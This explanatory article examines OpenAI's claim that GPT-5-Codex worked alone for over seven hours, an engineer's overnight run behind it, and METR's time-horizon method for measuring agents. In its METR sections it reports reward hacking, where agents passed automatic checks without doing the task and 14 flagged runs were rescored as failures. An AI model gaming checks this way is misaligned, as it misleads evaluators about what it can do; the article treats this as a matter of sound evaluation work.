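# OpenAI's claim that GPT-5-Codex worked on its own for more than seven hours

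## What OpenAI said, and the overnight run behind it

GPT-5-Codex is a coding model that OpenAI released on 15 September 2025. It is a version of GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, trained further for software engineering, and it runs inside Codex, OpenAI's set of programming tools. OpenAI said in its launch post, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that it had seen the model work on its own for more than seven hours at a time. Technology sites repeated the figure, some with changes. In December 2025 the OpenAI engineer Aaron Friel explained that the claim had begun with a job he left running on his laptop overnight.

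The figure is a run length, the clock time for which an agent keeps working without human input. It doesn't measure the difficulty of the work, which the evaluator METR expresses as a "time horizon" in hours of human labor.

### How a coding agent keeps going

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out its commands, returns the results and controls when the loop continues. One harness for GPT-5-Codex is Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal on the developer's machine. Its code is public, so outside teams can inspect or extend it, as VentureBeat noted at the launch.

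A run usually produces a diff, the set of lines it adds, changes or removes. Most projects then run their tests, which are small programs that call parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A developer who accepts the diff then merges it into the shared copy of the code.

Refactoring means restructuring existing code without changing what it does. It suits this kind of loop because the project's tests already define how the code must behave afterwards. The sample task in OpenAI's launch post is to refactor Gitea, an open-source program for hosting code, by passing a variable named ctx through the application. Gitea is written in Go, where adding a parameter to a function breaks every line that calls it. An agent on such a job would edit the function, run the compiler and the tests, repair the lines listed in the error messages, and run everything again. Each round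 fixes some failures and may reveal others. The agent can find the next thing to fix in the error messages, so no person has to supply the next instruction.

The loop needs a stopping rule. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to long Codex sessions, gives four reasons to stop: the checks pass, the agent reaches a maximum number of attempts, further rounds no longer fix problems, or a person must make the next decision. Only the first is a success. A run can also halt early because the harness requires permission and nobody is there to give it. Codex CLI had three permission settings at the launch: read-only with explicit approvals, free access within the project folder, and full access to the machine and the network. A substantial overnight job needs one of the two looser settings.

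The other obstacle is memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every file and test log uses some of it up. At launch, Codex CLI supported compaction, which summarizes a long session so that the agent can continue past the limit. But summaries lose detail, and long sessions drift. Vaughan describes agents that lose track of constraints from forty minutes earlier, make guesses that contradict their own earlier assumptions, and redo or skip steps because they have no record of what they have finished. These are a practitioner's observations, without measurements of how often the problems happen.

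One remedy is an execution plan, which OpenAI calls an "ExecPlan", a file where the agent records its goal, milestones, progress and decisions during a long task. Because the plan is saved on disk, it survives compaction and the agent can reread it. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), a guide to replacing old systems, uses one for a set of financial programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. The developer has the agent update the plan after each meaningful chunk of work, so that its progress list and decision log match the latest code and test results. When a test fails, the developer gives the agent the test with the old and new code, and asks for the smallest change that makes the two behave the same. A person starts each round in that guide, whereas an agent in an unattended run has to start the next round itself.

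### The claim and its wordings

In its launch post, OpenAI said that during testing it had seen the model "work independently for more than 7 hours at a time" on "large, complex tasks". In the same sentence, it said the model kept revising its code and fixing failed tests, "ultimately delivering a successful implementation".

The second part is the stronger claim, because an agent stuck on a test it cannot pass may also run all night and leave nothing to merge. OpenAI gave readers no way to check the success. It did not identify the task or the repository (the store of code the agent worked on). It did not say how many attempts there were, or how many long runs had failed or ended with a person stepping in. It gave no count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers pay for. It named no outside party that had examined the result, and it did not define "independently",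 so a reader cannot tell whether anyone approved a command or answered a question during the run.

On OpenAI's own podcast, released the same day, the Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux said that the model had worked internally "up to seven hours for very complex refactorings", and that OpenAI had not seen other models do this before. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* reprinted the remark. His "up to seven" is compatible with the post's "more than seven" if the longest run lasted about seven hours, allowing for rounding, but the two are hard to reconcile if many runs went well past seven hours. Sottiaux also spoke only of refactorings, while the post says "tasks", although the sentence just before the claim in the post gives "big refactors" as an example of complex work.

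Press reports moved further from the original. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025) ended its quotation at "7 hours at a time", leaving out the part about a successful result. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* described the model as working for over seven hours "on large refactors". VentureBeat quoted the claim and credited it to the company, but later in the same article stated as fact that the model "successfully executed refactor jobs" of more than seven hours.

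KnowTechie changed the meaning most. It wrote that OpenAI had designed the model to "think harder, longer, and, if necessary, seven hours straight". For models of this kind, "thinking" usually means the hidden reasoning text they generate before they act or answer. OpenAI had claimed seven hours of work, which includes editing files, running tests and waiting for them to finish. A slow test suite makes a run longer without any extra reasoning.

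### Friel's account

Friel works on tools for OpenAI's own engineers. He gave his account in an online talk for the company's public forum, transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay*. The host, Chris Nicholson of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, asked Friel how Codex had changed the way he framed problems. Friel replied that the "infamous now claim" of a seven-hour run started with a run of his own.

One evening he was on the couch, watching television with his wife and programming on the side. He happened to set his laptop not to sleep, and he left Codex working on a problem. When he woke the next morning, he was surprised to see that Codex was still working on the same problem.

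Friel said the diff came to about 500 lines, though he expected other engineers to assume that such a run had produced 100,000 lines of "slop". He called the change very complex and said he thought the agent had spent more than 200 turns working on the tests, running them and trying again. He merged the final change. He was struck by how long an agent with a concrete objective could keep going.

If the numbers are roughly right, the average turn took about two minutes and contributed only two or three lines to the finished diff. That is typical of hard debugging, where most of the time goes into finding out why something fails. The diff would also be small compared with OpenAI's sample refactoring of Gitea, which changes 3,541 lines across 232 files. Friel did not say how much of the two minutes went to the model's own work and how much to running the tests.

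The account shows that the run was real, that it did work an engineer wanted done, and that the result was at least merged. A merge is better evidence than a passing test, because somebody had to decide that the change was worth having. The run's length was an accident, and nobody had set up an endurance trial. The harness was almost certainly running on the laptop, because a job on OpenAI's servers would have continued with the lid closed.

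Friel did not identify the problem or the repository. He called the work a complex change and never a refactoring, so Sottiaux may have had a different job in mind. Friel also did not name the model version, and any run before the launch post must have used a model that was not yet public. The speakers agreed that the run came before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the later model for which OpenAI made a 24-hour claim. Friel did not say whether he had tried the same problem before, whether he edited the diff before merging it, or who reviewed it. In its launch post, OpenAI advises developers to review an agent's work before putting it into production, and says that Codex now reviews the vast majority of the company's own code changes. Friel gave his figures aloud from memory, and OpenAI has not released a log of the session.

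OpenAI wrote of "tasks" and of seven hours "at a time", which suggests more than one run, while Friel said that the claim "originated with" his run. Both can be true, since one surprising night may have led colleagues to try long jobs of their own before the launch. Or OpenAI may have turned a single anecdote into a general statement. The public record does not show which happened, and the number of long runs behind the claim could be one or several dozen.

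*How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), a written summary of the talk, repeats the figures of seven hours, roughly 500 lines and more than 200 turns. It doesn't independently confirm them, because Nicholson was the host and was passing on what Friel had just told the audience. The summary leaves out the merge and the laptop.

### Whether the published plan was part of it

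Friel said in December that he had also told the story at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, in October 2025. He spoke about execution plans there, in a session called "Shipping with Codex", and what people wrote afterwards is about the plan file. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, users reconstructed the file from the video, and one used Google's Gemini to fill in the text of the last four sections. On kau.sh, a developer who had watched the session described Friel as "credited with record-long sessions and token output". Neither source gives a line count or a number of turns for the seven-hour run, so the December version can't be checked against them.

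Soon after, Friel used his account on the code-hosting site GitHub to submit the official file to the OpenAI Cookbook, the company's public collection of how-to guides (friel-openai, 2025). He merged it on 14 October 2025. Its stated purpose was to help coding agents "stay on task for hours of work", and GPT-5-Codex was among the intended models. The template calls for plans that a newcomer with no knowledge of the project could carry out from the plan file alone. Asked whether teams should store old plans with their code, Friel replied that he had not reached a conclusion and that an agent might be "confused" by them.

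Friel may have used an early draft of the plan file for the original run, or he may have typed a short request and left Codex running overnight. Vaughan presents the plan file as what lets Codex sustain sessions of seven hours or more from a single prompt. But the template became public a month after the launch claim, and in the December talk Friel tied it to a different job, that day's demonstration, which had taken about 12 hours when he ran it the night before. For the demonstration he also used his own modified copy of Codex, with a helper agent that kept restating the goal to the main one. He mentioned no plan and no helper when he described the original run.

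The only outside user who reported times, the developer at kau.sh, got much shorter runs. He was enthusiastic about the template and had used it on about eight code changes. His agents now often worked for more than 30 minutes, and the longest run lasted about an hour. Those were ordinary jobs, which may not have needed more time.

### What OpenAI measured at the launch

At launch, OpenAI also published figures based on more than one run. The most relevant come from its own refactoring evaluation, a set of tasks from large, established repositories in Python, Go and OCaml. The Gitea change is the published example. GPT-5 scored 33.9% and GPT-5-Codex 51.3%, both at the "high" reasoning setting. Willison (2025), in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, wrote that the result is hard to judge without details of the evaluation, but that it at least shows where OpenAI had put its effort.

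The gain looks specific to this kind of work. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5%. GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on the 477 issues that OpenAI's systems could run at the time. Latent Space called the comparison "kind of a wash".

If the refactoring score of 51.3% is the share of tasks that the model completed correctly, then it failed on nearly half of the refactorings that OpenAI chose for its own test. A model that often fails could still produce one merged change after a night's work. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the company can tell how lucky Friel was.

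A second set of figures comes from OpenAI employees' daily use of Codex. The company sorted their "user turns" by the number of tokens the model generated. A user turn is one request and all the work that follows it, so Friel's 200 rounds of testing could all belong to a single turn. In the tenth of turns with the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the tenth with the most, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing, testing and trying again.

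This fits what Sottiaux said on the podcast, that the model answers simple requests quickly and has the "grit" for complex refactorings. It makes a long run easier to believe as a product of training rather than a freak event. But a job that goes from ten minutes to twenty has doubled just as much as one that goes from three and a half hours to seven. OpenAI gave no absolute times for the heaviest tenth, so the traffic figures do not show how often an employee's job lasted even one hour.

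## How long an agent runs and how hard a task it can finish

A run length, such as OpenAI's seven hours, describes one session. The time horizons that METR, a nonprofit, publishes for many leading models are statistical estimates, each based on many tasks.

### Run length

A run starts when a person sends a request and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or breaks down, or when a person interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of runs, which it calls "turn duration", in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

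Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, while users who attempt more ambitious jobs lengthen the run. Turn duration also rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggested that factors such as growing trust among heavy users and product improvements also contributed. Run length therefore depends on what people ask for and how closely they supervise, as well as on the model.

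### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person with little prior context needs to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. Software scores every task. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. In November 2026 it added some that should take people far longer, and it still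 rated difficulty by how long people take, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR then needs a human time for each task, so it pays professionals to attempt the tasks in the same computing environment as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and earn bonuses for success and speed. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, that is the square root of their product, so times of two and eight hours give a rating of four hours, rather than the ordinary average of five. The geometric mean reduces the effect of a few very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the agents' performance better. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on estimates, as it does for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the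 enlarged set. For a few machine-learning tasks, people instead get a fixed eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who used about that much time.

Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended.

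The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's successes against the logarithm of human time. With logarithms in base 2, the formula is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

- p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task with human completion time t.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

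The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the horizon h and the task length t. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the formula gives a success probability of one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b).

The formula predicts that a hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes, or about a fifth of its two-hour horizon. The slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

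The formula doesn't include the agent's own clock time, which matters only if a run hits METR's time limit. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and many agents write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact agent times, which vary greatly with the setup and the company serving the model. In a separate note for METR, Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

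Working time and time horizon differ even for people. Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to their human contractors, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Still, working for up to eight hours doesn't show that a person has an eight-hour horizon, and the same is true of an agent.

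### Four cases

METR's scale measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it, so an agent that completes a one-hour task in seven hours gets the same credit as one that completes it in five minutes. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the "required" horizon of a task from the "realized" horizon of a run. Repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the observed length often reflects error. In the paper's main example, an agent in a simulated software company had to get a repository's location from a colleague but asked the wrong person. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

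An agent that takes forty minutes to do a job that takes people seven hours has done harder work than the slow agent, but a claim based on clock time would rank it far lower. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks would take people an extremely long time and AI systems very little. If OpenAI had made GPT-5-Codex twice as fast without changing anything else, the model's runs would have been shorter, but its time horizon would have stayed the same.

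A long run can also consist of many short tasks. An agent could solve a thousand separate math problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour. At ten minutes per problem, the agent would run for about a week, while a person would need about six months of full-time work. METR still counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand agents could solve one problem each at the same time. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

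Refactoring can be either kind of work. Adding the same parameter throughout a program is partly repetitive, and several agents could split the files between them. Changing how those files depend on one another is harder to split. Friel's overnight run included more than 200 rounds of testing, which sounds like debugging, but he did not say whether fixing one failure depended on what the agent had learned from the others.

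An agent can also spend much of a long run waiting for slow tests. If Friel's tests took 90 seconds each time, 200 rounds would account for five of the seven hours. On a machine that ran them ten times faster, the same session would last about two and a half hours and produce the same diff. Slow tests add to the human completion time too, but only for the rounds a person would need. An engineer who found the fault after twenty rounds would wait half an hour.

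### Placing the overnight run on METR's scale

Placing the seven-hour run on METR's scale requires knowing how long the task would take a person. Friel gave the size of the diff and the number of turns, but neither converts into hours of human work. A 500-line change might take an engineer an afternoon or a couple of weeks, depending on how hard it is to work out the right changes.

OpenAI could use a log of the session to estimate how long Friel's job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) used a language model to make similar estimates for 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. Paying several engineers to do Friel's job from the same starting point would be more reliable but more expensive.

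Those engineers would have to be newcomers to the code. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors redo some of METR's programming work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. So Friel's guess at how long the change would have taken him would probably be too low for METR's scale. But the comparison covers only four jobs, which took the maintainers 20 minutes at most. The gap may be narrower on a job that takes days, because a newcomer has time to learn the code.

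Even an accurate estimate of how long the job would take a human would not establish the agent's horizon, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds at comparable tasks. One success is weak evidence of that rate. If Friel's job would take a newcomer seven hours and the slope is still 0.6, an agent with a seven-hour horizon would succeed on half of such jobs, and an agent with a horizon of an hour and three quarters would succeed on 23%. The first agent is only about twice as likely to succeed on a single job. If colleagues had left ten such jobs running and talked about the best one, the second agent would have had a 93% chance of at least one success, assuming that the jobs were independent.

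Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes a model's time horizon as based on the longest task the model can complete, then describes the curve correctly. The first description is imprecise, because the strongest model Kwa and colleagues tested succeeded on several tasks more than twice as long as its 50% horizon.

Running Friel's job repeatedly would not establish the agent's horizon either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's success rate on one job may therefore not predict its success rate on another of the same length. Estimating the horizon requires a range of different jobs, chosen before anyone knows how the agent will do on them.

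### When persistence is an ability

The length of the run does show that the agent did not stop and that its harness kept the session running for seven hours, without a crash or an unanswered permission request ending it early.

An agent's ability to keep working can matter a great deal. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed 16 to giving up too early. In those runs the agent submitted a nonsensical answer or one it had not checked. In 12 of 31 failed runs by GPT-4, an older model, the agent repeated an action that had already failed, and extra hours would only have produced more repetitions. This happened in only 2 of the o1 failures.

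Persistence is an ability when an agent uses what it learned in earlier rounds, so that continuing raises its chance of success. Evaluators can test for this by giving an agent a larger token budget and checking whether it completes more tasks. All the models that Kwa and colleagues tested this way did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the limit. GPT-5-Codex came out after these models and may keep improving for longer.

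An agent can also keep working long after it has made a mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to label the logs. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure became visible about two thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the log already contained evidence against the error, but usually no agent acted on it. Most of the tasks were research questions with no test suite. A coding agent gets clearer feedback from tests, but a failing test shows only that something is wrong, and the agent may still look for the cause in the wrong place.

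In that situation it may be better for the agent to stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question ends the run by the definition above, so an agent that guesses and carries on will record a longer run than one that asks, even if asking would save hours of work.

The merged diff is good evidence that the agent's persistence in Friel's run produced useful work, but it doesn't show how much of the night the agent needed. If the number of failing tests fell gradually until morning, the agent was probably working through a hard problem. If it spent six hours on a wrong idea and found the right one in the seventh, the run was long mostly because the agent was slow, and a better agent would have finished hours earlier.

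## METR's measurements of the models around GPT-5-Codex

The update log on METR's page of current measurements lists no time horizon for GPT-5-Codex in any entry up to May 2026. It goes from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely, so the omission isn't a judgment on the model.

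The comparison therefore has to use the OpenAI models released before and after GPT-5-Codex. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained further to make GPT-5-Codex. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out two months after GPT-5-Codex, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Both sets of estimates come from the original suite of 170 tasks. GPT-5-Codex probably has a similar 50% horizon of two to three hours, although a model's horizon need not fall between those of its predecessor and its successor.

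### One success from a model with a two-hour horizon

GPT-5's two figures are enough to work out how often METR's formula would have it succeed on a task that takes a person seven hours. Its odds of success are even at 137 minutes and four to one at 26 minutes, and these lengths are about 2.4 doublings apart. The slope is therefore:

b = ln 4 / log2(137/26) ≈ 1.386 / 2.40 ≈ 0.58

Seven hours is 1.62 doublings longer than 137 minutes, so the predicted success rate is:

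p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.58 × 1.62)) ≈ 0.28

An agent with GPT-5's curve would fail at a seven-hour task about 72% of the time. In ten independent attempts at different tasks of that length, it would have a probability of 1 − 0.72^10, or about 96%, of succeeding at least once. One success on a seven-hour task is therefore compatible with a two-hour horizon.

The calculation assumes that the overnight job would take a person seven hours, which nobody has established. If it would take a newcomer 40 hours, the same curve gives a success rate of about 8%, and ten attempts would still have a 58% chance of producing at least one success. The calculation also assumes ten attempts, which must be at different jobs because GPT-5 tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task.

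The shape of the curve is another assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in that range. The slope of 0.58 may therefore be an average of a flatter part of the curve and a steeper one, in which case success rates beyond two hours fall faster than that slope implies. With a slope of 0.9, GPT-5's chance of succeeding at a seven-hour task would drop to 19%, and its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 88%.

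GPT-5-Codex may also have done better than GPT-5 on the kind of work Friel gave it, as it did in OpenAI's refactoring evaluation. That would make a single success even less surprising.

### The model with a 24-hour claim

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the closest thing to a paired case, because OpenAI made a run-length claim about it and METR measured its time horizon. OpenAI's launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), states that in internal evaluations the company had seen the model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours". The wording is a little weaker than in September, when OpenAI said in one sentence that it had seen GPT-5-Codex work for more than seven hours and deliver a successful implementation. The November post says in a separate sentence that the model "will" keep iterating and deliver a successful result, so, strictly read, it does not say that any of the 24-hour runs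 succeeded.

The post also gives a reason for the longer runs: this was the first model OpenAI had trained to keep working through repeated compaction. This training removes one thing that used to end runs, and it can lengthen them without enabling the model to do harder tasks.

OpenAI's claimed run length more than tripled between September and November. METR's 50% horizon rose by 18% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its 80% horizon rose by about four minutes. METR has no figure for GPT-5-Codex, so the two comparisons start from different models, but the claimed run length clearly grew faster than the horizons. METR's 95% interval for the newer model's 50% horizon runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the upper end is about a quarter of the run length OpenAI claimed in November.

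These numbers are consistent with each other, but they make it unlikely that the 24-hour runs were routine successes on very hard tasks. If the agent worked at three times human speed, 24 hours of its work would equal 72 hours of human work, and the model's fitted curve puts its chance of success on a task that long at about 6%. The runs may have been slow or consisted of many smaller pieces of work.

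METR checked whether cutting the agent off early or using the wrong harness had lowered its figure. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's harness spend more tokens on each action. The model used the tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. Letting the agent run much longer would not have changed the result much, at least on METR's tasks.

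METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, and the estimated horizon fell below an hour. A simple harness with automatic compaction also did worse than METR's default. METR calls these findings preliminary because it could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks. It suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different workflows, and METR's own harness had been tuned much more. The results are weak evidence about how well Codex handles a large refactoring, but they do not support the idea that METR's choice of harness held the model back.

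Two further projects come nearest to the scale of OpenAI's claim. One was a program that works out when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text-based adventure game written to a specification. METR estimates that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and people scored the results by hand. The final model made two attempts at each project and an earlier version made three. All of them failed, as GPT-5's had, though one stargazing attempt got notably further. The fitted curve gives the model about a 16% chance of success at exactly 20 hours, so it was likely to fail at both projects, which limits what the failures show.

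Reward hacking had a much larger effect on the estimate. METR had GPT-5 screen 385 runs for cheating, and it flagged 27. Human reviewers judged that 14 of these were real cheating, and METR rescored them as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes, more than an hour above the headline figure. METR also found seven tasks that looked broken or ambiguous, and leaving them out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. With both changes, the horizon is about 5 hours 15 minutes, METR's most generous estimate but still well short of seven hours.

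METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood the review to concern only confidential information and changed no conclusions in response. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and that the report should not be treated as formal oversight. It isn't obvious whether OpenAI would have preferred a longer or shorter time horizon. A long one would have helped sell the model, while a modest one supported METR's main conclusion that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or operating beyond human control.

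### Limits of the metric

Time horizon estimates are imprecise. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks in the suite. Because all models face the same tasks, errors tend to shift their figures in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures. Even so, Kwa sees little sense in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another, which is about the size of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

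The estimate depends on few tasks, with only 14 in the original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. A developer could raise its model's horizon considerably, even unintentionally, by training it to solve one or two more of them. METR has published descriptions of its tasks, many of which involve machine learning or cybersecurity contests, and companies train their models on such work anyway.

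METR (2026) tested part of this worry by removing the public tasks, about 15% of the enlarged suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The test cannot detect training on tasks that merely resemble METR's. Kwa concedes that developers can train on anything that software can grade, which makes it hard to build a graded test that doesn't overestimate a model's performance in real work.

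The human times are also uncertain, particularly for long tasks, where METR mostly has estimates instead of timed attempts. METR calculated that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

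*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, similarly found the individual figures uncertain but was more favorable about the trend. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR discards, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This agrees with Kwa's defense of the original study, which set out to measure the rate of progress over several years and needed only rough values for each model. Rough values are also enough to place GPT-5-Codex at "a few hours".

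Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to merge. Friel's job came from real work and ended in a merge, so in that respect it was a harder test than METR's, but it had an existing set of tests to work against, which many real jobs lack.

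### Horizons in late 2026

METR has changed how it measures time horizons several times since it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks with more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting by removing a leftover penalty term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

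| Model | METR's suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original, 170 tasks | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original, 170 tasks | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | About 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original, 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged, 228 tasks, corrected fit | About 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | About 1 h |

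On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the same line as GPT-5-Codex. A month later, Opus 4.6 still had the longest 50% time horizon of any model METR had measured, so GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon was below 12 hours on the enlarged suite.

By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls it nearly saturated and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but already thought that forecast too conservative in March. When METR added an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

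METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November 2026 and introduced much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's time horizon, although the task suites differ.

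The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside OpenAI are lower too. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the study found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. GPT-5's curve on METR's original suite predicts a 44% success rate for three-hour tasks. So the agents of late 2026 succeed on OpenAI's own tasks of this length about as often as GPT-5 did on METR's cleaner tasks more than a year earlier.

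Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that METR-style charts mislead. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI sees internally. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability; METR did not measure them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

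Part of the gap may arise because METR rates tasks by how long they take newcomers, while OpenAI's figures presumably refer to people who know the company's code. On short jobs, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a newcomer's 40-hour week of work would take an insider two to eight hours. That would bring the two sets of results much closer together, though the ratio is probably smaller for work that lasts days.

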